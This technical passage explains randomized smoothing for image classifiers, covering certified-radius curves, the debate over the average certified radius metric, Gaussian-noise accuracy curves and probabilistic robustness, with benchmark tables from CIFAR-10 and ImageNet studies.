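Returning a label in deployment can take far fewer samples than certifying a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, voting over 100 noisy copies per image took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. The classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call, but on only 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit these abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the true robust radius. Such a change cannot alter the winning label, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that a system with a limited number of samples abstains.

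The guarantee can also fail by chance. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a false radius for each image, which allows for about ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. By Cohen and colleagues' correction formula, a measured certified accuracy of 43% on the full test set means a true value of at least 42.8%, with 99% confidence. Researchers leave this correction out of papers because it is so small.

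### Reading the curve

The certified-radius curve plots, for each distance r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure at every r. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following percentages on CIFAR-10, training a separate base network for each σ.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
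|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The curve starts at the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unmodified test images. An image counts toward this accuracy if it gets even a bare majority of correct votes, as 66% of images do in the row for σ = 0.5.

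The steepness of the curve depends on how vote shares vary between images. In the same row, accuracy drops by 11 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.75. Dividing these radii by σ gives 1.0 and 1.5, which correspond to lower bounds on p_A of 0.84 and 0.93, so about 11% of the test images have a bound between those two values. A steep stretch at small r means that many images have narrow majorities, while a long flat stretch means that the votes on most of the images still certified are nearly unanimous.

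The drop to zero comes instead from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The classifier still certifies 25% of images at 0.75 but none at 1.0. Some images at the cap may be robust to much larger changes, but 100,000 votes are too few to prove it, so a value of zero beyond the cap is not evidence of fragility. With a million votes, the cap for the same classifier would rise to about 1.09. Reports of a certified-radius curve should therefore state n and α as well as σ.

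### Choosing the noise level

Raising σ has two opposing effects. A given vote share certifies a larger radius, since R is proportional to σ. But the noisy copies are harder to classify, so the vote shares fall and more images lose their majority. In the table, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy by 30 points at r = 0 but increases it from 0 to 14% at r = 1.5.

The base network also has to be trained for the noise. A network trained only on clean photographs may fail completely on grainy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained each base network on images with added Gaussian noise of the same σ used for smoothing, a method called Gaussian training. Each row of the table therefore describes a separate classifier, with its own base network and noise level.

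A large image can tolerate more noise per pixel than a small one before its content becomes unrecognisable, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages blocks of 16 pixels, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. With σ = 1.0, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues correctly classifies 44% of images among 1,000 classes, close to the 47% their CIFAR-10 classifier achieves among only ten.

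Papers often combine the rows by taking the highest value in each column. On CIFAR-10 this "best σ" curve is 83, 61, 43, 32, 22, 17 and 14%. It shows what the method can achieve at each radius when σ is tuned for that radius, but no single classifier has this curve. The classifier that achieves 14% at r = 1.5 uses σ = 1.0 and has 47% accuracy on unmodified images, not 83%. The most useful tables list each certified accuracy beside the clean accuracy of the classifier that achieved it.

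### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. These were the first strong certified results on full-size photographs, and later papers still use them as a baseline. (Their summary table attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. That must be a slip, because the cap for σ = 0.5 is 1.91, and their detailed table gives the 19% to σ = 1.0.)

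The largest later gain came from separating noise removal from classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing Gaussian noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned-up copy. The two networks together count as one base classifier, so the radius formula applies without change. Both networks already existed and needed no further training.

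Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model for one step on each noisy copy instead of the usual long sequence. One step produces a blurry picture that mostly resembles the original, while the full sequence produces a sharper picture but may fill in details that belong to another class.

The next table compares the two sets of ImageNet results with the best of the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues list. Each entry uses the best σ for its radius, and the figure in brackets is the same classifier's accuracy at radius 0.

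| Radius | Gaussian training, 2019 | Best earlier method listed | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 39.8% | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy with the diffusion denoiser is 14 points higher than with any earlier method. Carlini and colleagues claim that it leads at radii up to 2, but their own table shows an ensemble-training method slightly ahead from 1.5 and ten points ahead at 3.0. They suspect that when the noise is very strong, diffusion models generate content that wasn't in the original image, which shifts votes towards the wrong class.

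Sampling probably explains part of the shortfall at 3.0. The ImageNet evaluation used 10,000 noisy copies per image, not 100,000, which lowers the maximum certifiable radius for σ = 1.0 to about 3.2. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows at most three dissenting votes in 10,000, compared with about 100 in 100,000. The same networks would certify more images at 3.0 with more sampling, though the published figures do not show how many more.

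The ordinary classifier was also trained on more images than ImageNet's standard training set contains, an advantage that most earlier methods lacked. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the extra data does not fully explain the improvement. Carlini and colleagues reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned on denoised ones. The best earlier method without extra data reached 60.4%. A fine-tuned classifier that had seen extra images reached 65.5%.

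Work from 2025 and 2026 reports smaller improvements. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improves on the 2022 method by two percentage points at radius 0 on ImageNet, or five of the 250 images tested, and by less at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrains the classifier to handle the diffusion model's errors. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this raises certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

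*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification by approximating the network near each image with a linear function and calculating the effect of the noise from that function. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast.

Combining several networks can also raise the curve. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different amounts of noise and compare ways of merging their outputs. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a version that takes a kind of median of the outputs certifies 51% at radius 0.5, and a version that weights the networks by their certified accuracy certifies 49%. At radius 0.75, the median version certifies 31% and the weighted version 36%. The median version also omits the varied noise in training, so the voting rule may not be the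 only cause of these differences. At radius 0.5, both versions are well below the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues reported. Sadig and colleagues compare their method only with plain smoothing and one other ensemble.

These four papers use different datasets, numbers of images and baselines, so their results do not show which method is best in 2026. On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* still aims to improve on the 2022 figures.

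### The average certified radius

Many papers summarise the whole curve by the average certified radius, or ACR. It is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with a radius of zero for every image that the smoothed classifier mislabels or abstains on:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)=y_i\}$$

This equals the area under the certified-radius curve, just as the average margin equals the area under the robust-accuracy curve.

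There is a reasonable case for the average certified radius (ACR), which uses every image, does not depend on an arbitrary choice of radius, and ranks two classifiers even when their curves cross. Apart from sampling error, it is also a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's average margin. Researchers have relied on it heavily. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that customised the base network and claimed the best results so far, eight reported the ACR, and seven made their claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

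Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon the average certified radius (ACR). One of their arguments uses a classifier that gives every image the same label. On images of that class, every vote is correct, so the certified radius reaches the maximum that the number of samples allows. That maximum grows without limit as the number of samples grows, and so does the ACR, even though the classifier has learned nothing.

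With two equally common classes, this happens at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that always returns the correct label and has p_A = 0.9 on every image, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001 for both.

| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

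The lead changes twice with the number of samples, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier stays ahead. At 100,000, its ACR is about 1.9, against 1.3 for the other classifier, even though it mislabels half the images. The full curves would show the difference clearly, because the constant classifier's certified accuracy stays at 50% up to a radius of 3.8, while the other's stays at 100% up to about 1.3 and then falls to zero.

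The example proves that a high ACR does not guarantee a useful classifier, but the argument is weaker on the usual benchmarks. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier's ACR is only a tenth of the cap, or 0.38 at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 samples. Plain Gaussian training scores 0.534 on CIFAR-10 at that noise level. The constant classifier would need more than 10¹⁷ samples per image to pass 0.844, the best score that Sun and colleagues report there.

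The second objection matters more in practice. The radius grows very unevenly with p_A, and its rate of growth is

$$\frac{dR}{dp_A}=\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2\right)$$

The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), increases with p_A at a rate of about 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and nearly 300σ at 0.999. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, about the same as raising it from zero to 0.78 on a hard image. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the radius is zero until p_A exceeds one half. A training method can therefore increase the average certified radius (ACR) by raising p_A further on easy images while neglecting hard ones.

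Sun and colleagues find this pattern in high-scoring methods. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training and for CAT-RS, a 2023 method that trains differently on easy and hard images.

| | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

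CAT-RS has an average certified radius (ACR) about a third larger. Its certified accuracy is 6.4 points lower at radius 0 but 14.8 points higher at radius 1.0, and the curves cross between radii 0.25 and 0.5. The better choice therefore depends on how large a change to the input the user expects.

Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian training in three ways to test whether favouring easy images is enough to raise ACR. They discarded training images with low p_A partway through training, trained more often on images with large radii, and replaced random noise with noise of the same length chosen to cause errors. At σ = 0.5 the modified training scored 0.760, with 59.3% accuracy at radius 0. Repeated runs averaged 0.759, so this is practically a tie with CAT-RS. At σ = 1.0 it had a clearer lead, scoring 0.844 against 0.815. On ImageNet it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best specialised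 method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

These experiments only partly support the charge of neglecting hard images. When Sun and colleagues only discarded low-p_A images at σ = 0.5, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as with plain Gaussian training, and certified accuracy was higher at the larger radii. Using the deliberately difficult noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding images lowered accuracy at radius 0 by nearly 5 points.

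The trade-off is not inevitable, either. In their ImageNet results at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both reach 43.6% at radius 0, and CAT-RS is ahead at every other radius in the table, though by only 0.4 points at radius 0.5. Its higher ACR therefore does not come with lower accuracy at any of these radii.

Sun and colleagues concede that the gains at large radii are real and that the field has made progress. Their evidence is strongest against using the ACR alone to decide which method is better when the curves cross, and it does not show that the methods developed to increase the ACR are worthless.

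### Reporting the distribution of p_A

For a fixed number of samples and a fixed α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all σ at each radius, as Carlini and colleagues do. For users with other sampling budgets, they propose publishing the empirical distribution of p_A, measured with a large number of samples. It gives the share of test images on which p_A is at least p, for each probability p from 0.5 to 1. Here p_A has to be the probability of the correct label, because otherwise images that the classifier confidently mislabels would count in its favour.

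One can calculate the certified accuracy for a different number of samples or α from this distribution without running the network again. Sun and colleagues estimate how many images a small device could certify at radius 0.5 with their CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1.0, using only 100 samples and α = 0.01. The radius formula requires a lower bound on p_A of Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. With so few samples, the bound is loose, and an image needs a p_A of about 0.81 to meet this requirement. The expected certified accuracy is therefore 31.6%, the share of images in the distribution with a p_A of at least 0.81. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the same classifier certifies 36.5%, about 5 points more.

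The conversion also works in reverse. Given a published certified-radius curve and its settings, a reader can divide each radius by σ and apply Φ to recover the distribution of p_A, as long as the number of samples was large. For a single σ, the two plots therefore hold nearly the same information on different horizontal scales. Values of p_A from 0.99 to 1 take up 2% of the axis from 0.5 to 1, but the corresponding radii cover almost 40% of the range up to the cap. Images with nearly unanimous votes are therefore more prominent on a plot of radii than on a plot of p_A, and images with narrow majorities are less prominent.

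A p_A of 0.9 means a certified radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0, so comparing distributions of p_A across noise levels still requires converting them to radii.

By this measure, one classifier is better than another only if its share of images is at least as high at every p from 0.5 to 1 and higher at one or more of them. This advantage then holds for any number of samples. Few of the methods that Sun and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 have such an advantage over each other. CAT-RS is better than two others at σ = 0.25, one at σ = 0.5 and two at σ = 1.0. Gaussian training has the lowest ACR at every noise level, but none of the newer methods is better than it by this measure, because it has the highest share of images at every p from 0.5 to about 0.65.

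## Gaussian-noise accuracy curves

A Gaussian-noise accuracy curve uses the same kind of noisy copies as randomized smoothing, but without the vote or the certificate. It shows how often the original network labels a single noisy picture correctly, averaged over the test set, at each noise level σ:

$$A(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=y\big]$$

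The inner probability is the per-image noise accuracy. Estimating it requires no attack or proof, so once the procedure is specified, the only error in the estimate is sampling error.

### Drawing the curve

1. Choose the values of σ, including 0, and space them closely where accuracy falls fastest.
2. For each test image and each σ, draw fresh noise and add it to the pixel values.
3. Either clip values below 0 and above 1 or leave them alone, and record the choice.
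4. Classify each noisy copy and compare its label with the true one.
5. Average over all copies and images.
6. Attach a confidence interval to each point.

The interval in the last step has to allow for two kinds of chance, the choice of test images and the choice of noise. With m images, k noisy copies of each, and a for the per-image noise accuracy, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[a]+\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]\Big)$$

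With one copy per image, this equals A(1 − A)/m. At 77.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±0.8 points. Extra copies shrink only the second term. Ford and colleagues ran ten trials for each point on their noise curves and drew one-standard-deviation error bars. These bars omit the first term if the trials redraw the noise but keep the same images. Testing two networks on the same noisy images makes the comparison more precise, because much of the chance variation cancels.

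### Why curves from different papers disagree

Clipping changes the noise most in very dark and very bright areas. For a black pixel value, it cancels every negative draw, which halves the average squared change and brightens the value by 0.4σ on average. A mid-grey value at σ = 0.1 almost never reaches the limits. At σ = 1.0, however, 62% of mid-grey values end up at exactly 0 or 1, and the typical change shrinks from 1.0 to 0.43. A clipped curve and an unclipped one can therefore differ greatly at high σ. (Clipping does not invalidate a smoothing certificate, because one can treat it as the first step of the base classifier.)

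Saving the noisy images as JPEG files can affect measured accuracy even more. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noise against the strongest Gaussian noise in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the benchmark's published JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. An ordinarily trained network lost much less, averaging 40.3% in memory and 36.6% on the files over all five noise strengths. The noise-trained network had apparently adapted to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression disturbs that independence.

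The value of σ also depends on the pixel scale. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has σ = 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and σ = 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many programs normalize images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 added after normalization is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.025 on the original pixels.

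Because averaging over pixels lets large images tolerate more noise, the curve also depends on whether noise is added before or after resizing. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels a side turns each pixel into a block of 49. If noise with σ = 0.35 is added after the enlargement, averaging each block reduces it to 0.05. Noise added before the enlargement becomes blotches seven pixels wide, which averaging within a block cannot remove. A noise curve is therefore reproducible only if the paper reports the pixel scale, clipping rule, image size, file format if any, and the stage at which noise is added.

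### Reading the curve

The curve's value at σ = 0 is the clean accuracy. As σ grows, the noise hides the image and accuracy approaches chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy may not fall with every increase in σ, since noise sometimes corrects a mistake.

A common summary is the σ at which accuracy falls to a stated level, such as 50%. It resembles the thresholds that psychologists measure for people, but the level has to be chosen carefully, because 50% accuracy is much closer to chance with ten classes than with 1,000, and a network with 45% clean accuracy may have no 50% threshold.

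The area under the curve, divided by the largest σ, is the average accuracy if every noise level up to that maximum is equally likely. Unlike the area under a robust-accuracy curve, this area is not an average distance. It depends heavily on the maximum σ, because a long stretch where accuracy is near chance adds almost the same area for every network.

The curve can show either absolute accuracy or the fraction of clean accuracy that a network retains. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for results in PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues. PRBench counts only the images that a network labels correctly without noise, and reports how often noisy copies of those images keep the correct label. The table gives these percentages for one network design on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise. The figures in brackets are the percentages multiplied by clean accuracy to approximate absolute accuracy.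 The noise strength γ is the benchmark's own setting and may not equal σ.

| Training | Clean accuracy | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.08 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 96.2 (91.2) | 61.9 (58.7) | 44.2 (41.9) | 30.6 (29.0) |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.2 (92.6) | 92.2 (86.1) | 83.4 (77.8) | 70.5 (65.8) |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 99.5 (83.4) | 96.7 (81.0) | 94.5 (79.2) | 91.5 (76.7) |

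Adversarial training retains the most accuracy at every strength, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it beats noise training in all settings. But the noise-trained network has higher absolute accuracy, by about 9 points at γ = 0.03 and 5 points at γ = 0.08. The adversarially trained network leads clearly only at γ = 0.12.

The bracketed figures are slightly too low because they omit images that a network misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly with noise. To close the gap at γ = 0.08, the adversarially trained network would have to correctly label about 31% of the noisy copies of images it misclassifies when clean. That seems unlikely for a network whose labels change so little. At γ = 0.1, the two networks are too close to rank.

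### Networks trained on noise

For a network trained only on clean photographs, a noise curve measures how well that training carries over to a new distortion. If the network was also trained on noisy images, the curve measures performance on a distortion included in its training, and a high score is weaker evidence about other distortions. Any comparison should therefore state which networks were trained on noise and at what σ.

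A network trained on noisy images can still misclassify many new images with the same level of noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15). With that noise added, the network classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 95% on clean test images. The noise-trained network saw fresh noise in every pass, so it could not simply memorise noisy images. It learned to recognise the training images through noise, but this ability carried over only partly to new images.

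The exact σ for this result is a little uncertain. Whenever Ford and colleagues trained with noise, they drew σ separately for each image, uniformly between 0 and a stated upper limit. If 0.15 is such a limit, the 77.5% is an average over noise levels from 0 to 0.15, and accuracy at σ = 0.15 itself would be lower.

Training on noise usually lowers clean accuracy. Siedel and colleagues measured this drop on CIFAR-100 with many kinds of random noise, including L2 noise, which resembles Gaussian noise. Their standard network had a clean error of 23.2%. Training with L2 noise of length up to 2.5 raised that to 29.0%, but lowered the average error over a wide range of noise types and strengths from 53.7% to 35.1%.

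They also propose scoring robustness to barely visible noise by dividing the increase in error by clean error. The standard network scores 12.4% and the noise-trained one −0.4%, where lower is better. These figures imply that the standard network makes fewer mistakes in faint noise, with an error rate of about 26.1% compared with 28.9%. The noise-trained network still scores better because this measure, like retained accuracy, counts only the damage that noise adds.

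Training on a mixture of three noise types worked better than training on a single type. The network trained on the mixture had an average error of 28.4% on noisy inputs and an error of 26.0% on clean inputs.

### Two networks with the same average

Even absolute accuracy at a fixed σ doesn't show how the errors are distributed across images. Suppose an "even" network correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image, while a "split" network correctly labels every noisy copy of 90% of the images and no noisy copy of the other 10%. Both have a noise accuracy of 90%.

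The two networks would behave differently in use. If a camera takes three exposures with independent noise and the system uses a majority vote, the even network's accuracy rises to 97.2%, while the split network's stays at 90%. But if a single error in 20 exposures is enough to cause harm, the even network fails on 88% of objects and the split network on only 10%. Their confidence intervals also differ, because extra noisy copies make the accuracy estimate more precise for the even network but not for the split network.

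Publishing the whole distribution of per-image noise accuracy would reveal the difference, just as the distribution of p_A does for a smoothed classifier.

### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define a measure that depends on this distribution. An image counts as a success if the network labels at least 1 − ρ of its random perturbations correctly, where ρ (rho) is the tolerated share of errors. The score is the share of test images that succeed:

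$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho\Big]$$

At ρ = 0.05, an image passes only if the network classifies at least 95% of its noisy copies correctly. The even network classifies 90% correctly for every image, so no image passes. At ρ = 0.2 the requirement drops to 80%, and every image passes.

| | Average noise accuracy | ProbAcc, ρ = 0.05 | ProbAcc, ρ = 0.2 |
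|---|---|---|---|
| Even network | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Split network | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At ρ = 0.5, an image counts as correct if at least half its copies are classified correctly, so the score describes the typical copy. This score can differ from average accuracy. The even network scores 100% at ρ = 0.5, although its average accuracy is 90%. Robey and colleagues state that for symmetric noise, such as Gaussian noise, their training objective at ρ = 0.5 becomes the ordinary average, but this isn't true in general.

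Shrinking ρ makes rarer errors count, and at ρ = 0 an image fails if its errors have any positive probability. If the perturbations all lie within a distance ε, this is practically the worst-case requirement at budget ε. Gaussian noise can reach every possible input, so at ρ = 0 almost any network that uses more than one label fails on every image. Robey and colleagues use bounded noise in their experiments, drawn uniformly from the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only about 0.018.

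In high dimensions, the required margin approaches the worst-case margin extremely slowly as ρ, the fraction of noise draws that may be misclassified, shrinks towards zero. With a flat decision boundary and noise drawn uniformly from the L2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary must be at least 0.021 from the image for ρ = 0.01 and 0.043 for ρ equal to one in a million. Worst-case robustness requires a distance of 0.5. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how large the gap between random-noise and worst-case robustness can be for real networks. Their training method minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of random draws.

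| Training | Clean | Average in noise | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Standard training beats adversarial training at ρ = 0.05 and loses to it at ρ = 0.01. The probabilistically robust network leads at every ρ in the table and comes last under attack. (The paper claims a lead of more than six points over all other methods at ρ = 0.01, but its own table gives 5.7 over the closest.)

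Testing small values of ρ also takes many samples. With 100 copies per image, ρ = 0.01 allows one error. An image with a true noise accuracy of 98% should fail, but it passes about 40% of the time. Showing with 99.9% confidence that an image meets ρ = 0.01 takes about 690 copies with no errors, and for ρ equal to one in a million it takes about 6.9 million.

### Later work on probabilistic robustness

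Robey and colleagues (2022) also argue that the relaxed, probabilistic requirement is easier to learn. They prove that for some families of classifiers, it takes no more training data than ordinary accuracy, while worst-case robustness takes far more. That result doesn't extend to every family. Ordinary accuracy is learnable whenever a family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves that a finite VC dimension is not enough for the probabilistic requirement if the set of perturbations can be arbitrary and the learner must choose a classifier from the family itself.

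In PRBench, which covers 229 networks and seven datasets, Zhang and colleagues find that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of strength 0.03 and ρ = 0.01, adversarial training scores 98.0%, compared with 94.9% for training on uniform noise and 92.6% for Robey and colleagues' method.

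These scores again exclude images that the network mislabels when clean. Multiplied by clean accuracy, they become about 82.2%, 89.4% and 83.2%, which puts noise training first and adversarial training last. Zhang and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not robustness, and they think the earlier paper's code probably included such images by mistake. But the formula for ProbAcc compares each predicted label with the true one, so an image that stays mislabeled already counts as a failure, and excluding it removes that failure from the score. The suggestion that separate methods are unnecessary is therefore much better supported for retained accuracy than for absolute accuracy.

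*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents the newest method. It draws damaging changes to each image at random, by combining gradient steps with noise, rather than searching for the most damaging one, and it gives slightly less weight to the most extreme changes. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, it scores 80.6% at the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.0% for ordinary adversarial training, but its accuracy under a PGD attack is 32.5%, compared with 45.8%. The noise scores must be for retained accuracy, since on CIFAR-100 they exceed 90% for a network with 50% clean accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the new method still does better there when the scores are converted to absolute accuracy.

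The theory in the 2026 paper explains less of this gain than it seems to. Several terms in its lower bound on noise accuracy cancel, leaving a simple inequality. A mislabelled copy has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the share of mislabelled copies is at most the average loss under noise divided by ln 2. Ordinary noise training minimises that average, but the comparison includes no noise-trained network.

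The weights are also nearly equal in practice. With the suggested setting of 0.001, two images whose losses differ by 5 receive weights that differ by half a percent. Removing the weights lowers the score at the strongest noise from 67.1% to 64.0% for one CIFAR-100 network, but another scores 59.8% with or without them. Repeated training runs would show whether the weights help.

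## What accuracy in noise implies about the nearest error

Measuring noise accuracy takes far less computation than measuring the worst-case margin, so it would be useful to derive the margin from noise accuracy. This can be done exactly if the error set E has a simple enough shape.

### A flat boundary

Suppose that E is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary, and that this boundary passes at distance d from the horse photograph x. Let w be the direction of length 1 that points from x straight at the boundary. A noisy copy x + η is an error if the noise carries it at least d along w. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the movement along w is a single random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The error rate μ, which is one minus the per-image noise accuracy, is therefore

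$$\mu=\mathbb{P}[\,w\cdot\eta\ge d\,]=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹ is negative below one half.

If the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at distance 5.54, about 24 times as far away. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula because only movement along w matters. The noise also moves the image by about 0.1 in each of the other 3,071 directions, but those run parallel to the boundary. Drawings in two or three dimensions are misleading here because, as Ford and colleagues point out, a typical noisy copy in three dimensions is only 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

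*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already described the effect for a linear classifier. In 2,500 dimensions, the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest change that fooled it.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

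The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors in noise become rarer. A margin of 0.5, the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10, requires an error rate of about three in ten million at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5.0 away. A change of that size to an ImageNet image is almost invisible.

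As with certified radii, the number of samples limits how large a distance we can establish. If 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 produce no errors, a flat boundary is at least 0.34 away with 95% confidence, but the same result is consistent with a distance of 3.

### The same formula as the certified radius

Randomized smoothing uses this expression too. If the correct label is the most frequent one, p_A equals 1 − μ, and the symmetry of the bell curve gives

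$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This number is a guaranteed lower bound on the smoothed classifier's margin, whatever the shape of E, but only a prediction of the base classifier's margin. The prediction is exact if the boundary is flat. With two labels and a flat boundary, the two classifiers have the same boundary, so the certified radius equals the margin of both.

A smoothed classifier's certified-radius curve is calculated from the base network's accuracy on noisy copies of each image at one σ. A paper that reports both high noise accuracy and a good certified-radius curve at σ = 0.25 is therefore reporting the same evidence in two forms. Independent evidence would have to come from a different test, such as an attack on the base network or an evaluation on another distortion.

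### How closely trained networks follow the line

Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the nearest errors of neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image. They compared this predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD attack could find within an L2 distance of 1.

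The test, published in 2019, covered five networks. The three CIFAR-10 networks had the same design, but one had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one was trained with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4. The two ImageNet networks used the Inception v3 design, one with ordinary training and one with noise training. Ford and colleagues found no suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network to include.

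Most points on their plots lie close to the straight line that the formula predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than the networks' errors in noise would lead us to expect, and that explaining them requires no strange property of the decision boundary.

The agreement is looser than it looks in the plots. Each point shows the medians for a group of 50 images, which hides some of the scatter between images. PGD also gives only an upper bound on the distance, so the true margins may fall below the line. Results for three slices through image space show how much the fit can vary.

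| Image and wrong label | σ | Error rate | Flat-boundary prediction | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, any label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
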